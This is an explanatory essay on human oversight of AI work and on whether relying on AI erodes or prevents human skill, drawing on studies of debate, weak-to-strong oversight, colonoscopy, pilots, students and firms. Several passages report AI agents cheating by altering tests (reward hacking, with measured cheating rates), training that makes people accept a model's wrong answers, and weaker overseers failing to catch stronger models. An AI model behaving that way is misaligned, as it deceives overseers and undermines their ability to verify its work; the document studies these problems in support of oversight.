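European law already expects people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to interpret and override them. But in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the law's approach poorly suited to systems that mostly work without people.

### A standard from outside the system

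If an AI writes a program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task will probably affect both. The program will then pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. A person who writes down a few cases and their correct results beforehand can check the program against them independently.

Independence also determines how much a second reviewer adds. In the example with 20 errors, one reviewer missed five. A second reviewer with the same detection rate would catch about four of those five if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, but might catch none if both tended to overlook the same things. Adding the second reviewer could also raise the number of sound outputs wrongly flagged from 49 to as many as 96.

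An AI may also learn to satisfy a test without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A model asked to fix a program might alter the test so that the broken program passes. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a comparison by the safety company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and over 10% for models from several other developers. Gray Swan points out that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate adds up. At 0.8%, an agent with 1,000 chances to cheat would do so about eight times.

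A checker who wants an independent standard should keep some tests where the AI can't access them. She can also protect her judgment by forming an opinion before she looks at the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision first. If the answer is a number, even a rough estimate made beforehand will reveal a tenfold error.

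### Helping people judge systems that know more than they do

As AI systems take on harder work, fewer people know enough to check it. Researchers have therefore studied whether less knowledgeable people could judge it well with help.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment using questions that experts could answer reliably but neither ordinary people nor a language model could. This let them test people who had no access to the right answers and then score them against the experts. Some questions came from academic exams, and others were about a long story that people had very little time to read. When people discussed the questions with the model, which they knew to be unreliable, their accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than the model's alone and much higher than their own without it.

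Another idea is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for different answers, and a person judges which has the better case. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. A judge who couldn't have found the answer herself may still be able to settle the one point on which the debaters disagree. For example, if one AI claims that a contract contains a penalty clause, the other can ask it to quote the clause.

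In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading a single argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates worked better. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, people debated the meaning of stories that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from one adviser, who might be arguing for a wrong answer. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

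In these experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge because they had read the story. They could quote it, and the judge could understand the quotes. But a disagreement about advanced physics may depend on a step that the judge can't follow. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges, debate helped with questions about texts the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on questions where the judge had all the material and lacked only the ability to answer them.

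Training can also make an AI's mistakes harder to spot. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on difficult reading tasks and 18 on difficult programming tasks. The training did not make the model better at either kind of task.

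More recent work has examined when the methods fail. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge statements about Covid-19 and climate change. People who heard two AIs debate were about 10% more accurate than people who consulted one AI. The benefit was greater for those who already held mainstream views than for sceptics.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. They used four games and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player should score about 10 points out of 11, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates, but in only 13.5% of games of hidden identities, 10.0% of attempts to find malicious code, and 9.4% of war games. These results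 suggest that a method that works for one kind of task may fail badly on another, but they don't show how well people would do, because no humans took part.

How much people trust an AI's help also depends on what it shows them. In a 2025 study at Google DeepMind, Rishub Jain and colleagues had people check facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Quotations work well in a debate for the same reason, because the judge can read them for herself. But someone who can't understand the evidence has to take the AI's word for it.

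### Where human judgment still led in 2026

In some kinds of work, experts were still better judges than the best AI systems in 2026. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and that the researchers felt confident about.

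That left 92 pairs. Researchers who hadn't taken part in a given discussion would agree with its verdict an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the verdict 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so the rerun is weak evidence that models have become worse, but it shows no sign of improvement either.

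*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. They found the task difficult, and before the discussions, estimated agreement among them was only 53%. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgments raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. The human lead was therefore measured on fairly clear cases. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both sides had too little chance to think. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 couldn't search the web.

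Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, though a proposal can answer the question perfectly and still not be worth a year's work.

AI systems look much stronger when they can try things out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design one experiment after another while a separate AI wrote the code. The standard for each of the eight tasks was the best attempt by at least two human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat that standard. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same result, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

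The models in *TasteVal* could see the results of each experiment before planning the next, while those in *TASTE* had to judge a plan nobody had tried. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests giving AI the research tasks whose results are numbers that anyone can check. People would still decide which numbers are worth improving, and would work on questions that are hard to measure, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

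Two studies from November 2026 also separate choosing a question from working on it, but their results differ. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did as well as the researchers' communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The second study scores proposals by how closely they resemble what researchers went on to do, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a failure.

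Epoch's staff judged AI on ordinary office work as well as research. In October 2026 they gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues note that, on every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while a designer made a clean, simple chart.

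A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six newer models and reported that again none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

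Part of Epoch's standard is house style, and another organisation might have accepted some of the work. The models can also meet the standard on simpler tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that job. But Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so as graders they would probably have passed work that Epoch's staff rejected.

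## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work?

People mostly learn to judge a kind of work by doing it. Epoch's staff could reject a crowded chart partly because they had made many charts themselves. If AI does the work, experienced people may get worse at it, and beginners may never become good enough to notice when something is wrong.

### Taking the AI away

To find out whether people have a skill, researchers have to test them without the AI, on the same task or a new one. Ideally they do this days or weeks later, because people can remember something for ten minutes without having learned it.

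People's good results with an AI don't show how well they would do without it. Suppose a clinical officer diagnoses 75% of her patients correctly before her clinic adopts an AI, and 90% a year later with its help. Her accuracy without the AI might have risen to 80% or fallen to 70%, and the 90% figure doesn't show which.

If the true figure is 70%, she has lost five percentage points, which is deskilling. But officers at a clinic without AI might have improved from 75% to 80% in the same year through ordinary practice, in which case she is ten points behind where she could have been. A student has little skill to lose, so to detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare students who used AI with similar students who didn't.

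Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that few studies can measure people's unaided skills on a large scale. AI companies see millions of conversations but not what their users can do alone, while the experiments that test this seldom have more than about 1,000 participants. Fan describes one exception, an online learning platform with records of 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the problems that an AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work, but they remembered less in supervised tests.

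Psychologists knew long before AI that people can do well in practice but learn little, as students can when they reread a passage instead of practising recall. They use the term *desirable difficulties* for challenges that make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. People may therefore learn less when an AI removes those challenges.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help in the middle part of the experiment. In the final part, without AI, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People consistently did better with the AI than they did afterwards without it. But the people who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with, so experiments that assign the AI at random are more informative.

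### Do experienced people get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a small camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without it.

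Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to such a system performed without it. The 19 experienced endoscopists worked at Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

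That is a large drop in a short time. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have made less effort when the AI was off, which would be bad for patients but wouldn't mean the doctors had lost skill. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a study of this design cannot separate these explanations.

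The drop is harder to interpret because doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived. AI normally raises this figure, so either the doctors' own detection had fallen too far for the AI to make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial has since tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least five millimetres across.

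| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Five of the 13 doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the start, six less often, and two about as often. Given the margin of error, the trial doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points for the experienced group. The AI made no measurable difference to this group while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

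The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes around the screen less when an AI was marking polyps, a habit doctors might carry over to examinations without AI. They also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors' growing experience may have hidden a loss.

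Nobody has yet shown that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. But even a temporary loss could harm patients if a hospital's AI breaks down, because its doctors would have to work without it immediately.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

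Studies of other skills have found a similar difference. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined earlier studies of what happens when people stop using a skill. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. A drop that large would put someone who had been average below about nine-tenths of the people who had just finished training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones.

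A long career doesn't seem to protect people much from losing skills. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well a pilot could fly a landing approach by hand.

These findings are worrying because AI mainly takes over mental work. But the research Arthur and his colleagues reviewed covered people who had stopped using a skill altogether. Someone who reviews an AI's work every day still practises part of the skill, and how much she keeps probably depends on how closely she reads it.

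### Do beginners fail to learn?

One of the largest experiments with learners took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. In each session, the pupils solved practice problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group could use GPT-4 through a chat interface. A second group had a version called GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and included advice from teachers. The third group had only textbooks and notes.

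Compared with the third group, which had no AI, practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. But in the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the third group, so the tutor avoided the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. But GPT Tutor had the correct solutions as well as giving hints, whereas GPT-4 on its own got about half the problems wrong, so some pupils may have learned its mistakes. A model from 2026 would seldom make those mistakes, so pupils would be less likely to learn errors but more tempted to copy.

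Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people, most of them working programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

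The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, which was not a significant difference, although four people without AI failed to finish the second task. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI typically ran into three errors while working, and people with it only one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people material that was on the quiz.

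Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
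| Began by asking questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first and fourth rows worked in almost the same way, except that those in the first row asked about the code afterwards. These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the keener programmers may simply have asked more questions. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no difference to quiz scores, so effort without thought doesn't seem to help.

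The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 55 students twice. On one task, the students without AI took nearly twice as long, but they did better on both quizzes. By the second quiz, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. Few people would remember code they hadn't written, so this result on its own is weak evidence about learning. Fan also cites an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

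AI may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the larger of two such experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was much wider in an earlier, smaller experiment (57% against 74%), but the researchers had excluded more weak participants from the group without AI than from the group with it.

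Most of the harm was among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who had used it for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without AI, who skipped 7%. These groups had scored about the same on a short test at the start.

A 15-minute session can hardly have destroyed anyone's ability to work with fractions, so the people who asked for answers more likely missed the practice that the others got, or lost the will to try. Their pay didn't depend on solving the problems, so some may have skipped the last ones out of annoyance at losing the tool.

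A widely reported study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. In the ChatGPT group, activity in different parts of the brain was less closely connected. After the first session, most of that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Kosmyna and colleagues warned of a build-up of "cognitive debt".

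The recordings are consistent with people thinking less about an essay when ChatGPT writes much of it. They don't show harm to anyone's brain or writing ability, because brains may also work less hard when a task becomes easier. In a fourth session, some of the ChatGPT users had to write without it, and their brain activity was still less connected than that of people who had written without tools from the start. But only 18 people took part in that session, and the comparison group had already practised writing without help three times.

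### When people learn from the AI

At work, people sometimes keep what they gain from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company introducing an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that agents who had used the AI kept some of their gains during system outages. The less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

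The outages were not a planned experiment, and the study covered one kind of work at one company. Still, the result has a plausible explanation. An agent could revise the AI's suggestion, see how the customer reacted, and use what she learned with the next customer. Tsipursky notes that a student who copies a complete solution may miss this kind of practice.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students can learn more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI they liked. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they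 wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant.

The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. Those who mainly asked the AI to explain things kept their gains in test scores. Those who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they had to write alone. Students with higher grades tended to gain more than weaker students, so AI might widen the gap between them.

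*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students in Berlin studied part of an economics textbook for 25 minutes, some with an AI tutor as well. Those with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, enough to move an average student ahead of about 59% of those who had only the book. Students with weaker results on an earlier test benefited most, as did those who said they were less prone to procrastinate. The test came immediately after the study period, so we don't know whether the benefit lasted.

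AI can also coach people. Fan describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. The participants wrote the responses themselves, and the AI assessed the responses and gave advice. Most aspects of the participants' skill improved by almost one standard deviation.

Averages over many studies are weak evidence on this question. Fan cites an analysis of AI in mathematics education that found a moderate benefit but also strong signs that journals were more likely to publish positive results. In a review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they tested for. Even without these problems, an average that combines AI that gives answers with AI that gives hints would be little help in estimating the effect of either.

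### What separates helpful from harmful use

The clearest difference is between an AI that explains and one that gives answers. Of the studies so far, only the Turkish experiment randomly assigned people to one or the other. In the American essay experiment, the programming experiment and the fraction experiment, people chose what to ask for. But the pattern was similar each time, though participants ranged from students to professional programmers.

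Something similar may happen over several years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed signs of heavier AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who had taken part in two elite competitions that don't allow AI. One explanation is that the people who get into those competitions use AI alongside their practice instead of letting it replace their practice.

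It also seems to help if people attempt the work before the AI does. Kumar's participants did, and so did the programmers who fixed their own errors. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, a 2024 study of 52,000 users of an online chess platform, found that players improved after getting AI feedback on their failures but got worse after feedback on their successes. However, they were much more likely to ask for feedback when they had succeeded.

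AI Consult follows this order, with the officer writing down her own assessment before the program comments on it. That may be why officers' first entries drew fewer red alerts over time. Some employers now also require workers to make an attempt first. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that the oil company Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI.

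But making people wait for AI help doesn't necessarily get them to try on their own first. Fischer and colleagues split their AI users into two groups. One could use the tutor for all 25 minutes, while the other had to read the textbook alone for the first ten. The researchers expected the second group to do better, but the first group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with unrestricted access began with a few questions and gradually asked more, while those who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor became available.

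Beginners may also need more direct help than experts. Fan describes a semester-long experiment in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. The odds that a student would revise her work were about three times as high with feedback on what to change as with only prompts to reflect. Revising doesn't prove that a student has learned anything, but a student who doesn't know what to do with a reflective question won't learn much from it.

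Whether people expect a test may matter too. The American and Berlin students knew they would take one without AI, and they earned more for right answers. Shen and Tamkin's programmers received a fixed fee and were told to work as fast as possible. The people in the fraction experiments knew they would have the AI for only some of the problems, but their pay didn't depend on their answers. None of these experiments varied the expectation of a test separately, so the difference in results may have other causes. Expecting a test isn't enough by itself, since the Turkish pupils took an exam at the end of every session. But a test also gives people practice in recall and shows them what they still can't do.

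### Asking for too much help

People may know how to use AI well and still not do it. In 2025 Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported an experiment with chess players. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year's training, about half of them 18 or younger. They practised online at home for 12 weeks. Everyone received automatic tips at important moments, and one group could also ask for help at any time, including being shown the best move.

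The players who could ask for help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who couldn't, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The difference was still there weeks after training ended. Since both groups had AI, the experiment doesn't show whether either improved more than players would have without it.

At first the players asked for little help. By the end of the three months, they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. INSEAD Knowledge reports that they increased their use even though they knew full well that they were relying on it too much. One player told the researchers that using the option "won't win me games against humans later on." Both strong and weak players overused the help. Players who enjoyed chess for its own sake resisted somewhat better, but they still asked for too much. Many players also said the extra help made practice less enjoyable.

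*Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), a study of teenagers using an AI mathematics tutor, reports that pupils who intended to learn often didn't act on that intention. They asked for help but rarely asked for clarification or checked whether the answer met their goal, and their performance dropped.

This seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment, in which unrestricted access worked better. But the Berlin students studied for only 25 minutes, whereas the chess players' restraint wore off over weeks. The kind of help also differed, since a student who asks a tutor about a textbook still has to understand the reply, while a player who sees the best move no longer has to work it out.

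Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many they can have. The chess experiment didn't test either idea, and the Berlin results are a reason to be careful about delays. The evidence is better for limiting what the AI reveals. The chess players learned more when they couldn't ask for the best move, and the Turkish pupils avoided the harm when their tutor gave hints instead of answers.

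## How much human skill should be kept in reserve?

People who supervise a reliable machine get little practice at the work they must take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in her 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, because the machine does the routine work that used to keep people skilled and leaves them the unusual situations, which are harder. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training people.

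Office work now has the same problem. According to Singh and colleagues, AI writes about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. When the AI is unavailable or can't handle a request, an engineer has to write the code unaided. Google could keep its engineers in practice by having them write more code themselves, but work would be slower.

### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

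Gan and Gan study an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The staff and the checker each supply evidence about whether a piece of work is wrong, and the amounts add up. People without special training supply 0.25 units. Training and practice add more, and so does the checker. If *E* is the total and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the share of errors caught is

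Φ(√*E* − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate. The table uses this formula to show what one unit of trained skill is worth.

| Automated checker | Errors caught without trained skill | Errors caught with one unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 30% |
| Weak (2.25 units) | 47% | 59% |
| Strong (16 units) | 99.1% | 99.4% |

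With the strong checker, a unit of human skill catches only two or three more errors in every thousand. That skill is still very useful when the checker fails, but if failures are rare, the organisation has little reason to pay for it.

Gan and Gan then let the organisation choose how much practice and training to provide. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time. The next table shows what happens when the checker fails after a long period of working well.

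| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 0% |
| Trained skill | 5.12 units | 0.48 units |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

Total evidence falls from 7.62 units to 5.37 when the weak checker fails, and from 16.73 to 0.73 when the strong one fails. After the strong checker fails, people catch only a few more errors than they would with no training. They start retraining immediately, so most of the damage comes early.

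Over a long history, the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but during interruptions it misses more (41.3% compared with 23.0%). Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error. A company that corrects invoices can reasonably care about the average, but a hospital may want a minimum standard that holds even during interruptions. In the illustration, being able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker.

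People can also compensate for weak skills by questioning more of the work they check. If the organisation accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors when the strong checker first failed, up from 21.5%.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to show how the mechanism works, and didn't measure them in a real organisation. The mechanism applies only when a better checker makes human skill less useful, and some tools make it more useful. Njeri's ability to recognise a heart murmur became more useful when a program began signalling when to listen. In Gan and Gan's formula, too, skill and the checker can make each other more valuable if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (less than about 2.3%) and catches fewer than half the errors. Even then, improving the checker reduces investment in skill once the checker can catch half the errors without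 trained people. The formula also assumes that people and the checker make independent mistakes, so it doesn't apply if they tend to get the same cases wrong.

### Why a promise to retrain isn't enough

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the checker fails. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill to meet its standard and loses 10% of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. People must then make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have. If they start with exactly 1 unit, they have 0.9 in the second round, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth, so they fall short in three of the four.

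To have 1 unit left in the fourth round, they need to start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The exponent is 3 because skill fades three times between the first round and the fourth. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the organisation needs to start with 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the skill its standard requires. Long delays greatly increase this starting amount. If training took 12 periods instead of four, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2 units.

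The same arithmetic applies to staff who leave. A hospital that needs ten qualified people and loses a tenth of them each period would have to start with 14. It could start with fewer if some trainees were about to qualify, if it could borrow experts, or if doing the work by hand kept its own staff in practice during the interruption.

An organisation also has to find out how much skill it has. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise sound work and testing people with the checker switched off. But small tests aren't precise enough to show a gradual decline. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones has a standard error of about 0.8 units. In their illustration, an organisation with a medium-strength checker would lose only 0.37 units in a period without practice.

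### Which workers does a firm keep in practice?

Firms have to decide who gets the practice as well as how much to provide. Singh and colleagues analyse this choice for workers who are less skilled than the AI, so involving them lowers output today. They separate progress in AI's *capability*, which is how good its output is when it works, from progress in its *reliability*, which is how often it works.

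Let *h* be how closely the firm involves a worker in the work, from 0 to 1, and π the share of the time the AI fails. In their theory, an involved worker learns at a rate φπ, because she needs failures to practise on, and an uninvolved worker loses skill at a rate γ. Her skill stays level when learning balances loss, or *h*φπ = (1 − *h*)γ, which gives

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

In one of their examples, φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.3. If the AI fails 45% of the time, the worker needs 57% involvement to keep her skill. If it fails 10% of the time, she needs 86%, and if it fails 1% of the time, she needs 98%.

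*The Institutional Window* (2026) calls this the reliability paradox and applies it to radiology, where AI performs well. It calculates that to preserve their unaided skill, radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying it. The figure depends on the assumption that people learn more from an AI's failures than from checking its correct answers. It may be too high for radiologists who form their own opinion first, since they practise on every case, including those the AI would have got right.

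A firm whose workers can't easily leave gives the most practice to the least skilled. They have the most to learn, and it's cheaper to bring a beginner up to a useful level than to make a good worker better, because pay rises faster at higher levels of skill. The firm gives workers only enough practice to reach the level of skill they need to take over when the AI fails. If it expects more reliable AI, it lowers that level. More capable AI doesn't change the level, because the workers' skill matters to the firm only when the AI isn't working.

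The pattern can reverse when workers can change jobs. Many will prefer an employer who helps them build skills, so firms that pay similar wages can compete for staff by offering practice. Giving practice to people who are already good lowers a firm's success rate less. Suppose an AI gets 90% of tasks right, and involving a person moves the success rate halfway towards what she would achieve alone. Involving someone who gets 30% right lowers the rate to 60%, but involving someone who gets 80% right lowers it only to 85%. Extra skill also raises a strong worker's future pay by more, so the offer of practice attracts her more. Firms may therefore give the most practice to the strongest of the workers whom the AI outperforms, and little to beginners.

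More capable AI now increases the practice that firms offer, because workers have more to learn from it. More reliable AI can increase or reduce the amount of practice. In one example, firms offer the most practice when the AI fails about half the time.

Workers take their skills with them when they leave, so firms also have less reason to train them. If workers pay little attention to what they will learn in a job, firms that compete for staff provide less practice than a firm whose workers can't leave. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one of two identical firms trains its workers, while the other hires from the same pool without training anyone. The firm that doesn't train earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47). Each firm may therefore be acting sensibly while the industry keeps too few people in practice.

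### The augmentation trap

A manager who decides how much staff use AI may leave the job before they lose much skill. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) describes a worker whose skill drifts towards a level set by how much of the work she still does herself. If she uses AI for a quarter of her work, her skill ends up at three-quarters of its potential.

The worker may still choose to use the AI, because the gain is immediate while the loss is gradual. A person who fully understands this trade can reasonably accept being less productive in the end. Caosun and Aral call this outcome *steady-state loss*. They use *augmentation trap* only for cases where the worker is worse off over her whole career than if nobody had introduced the AI. Her own informed choice can't lead her into the trap, because she could have refused to use the AI. The trap requires a decision-maker who cares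 less about the future than she does, or who ignores what her skill is worth to her outside the job.

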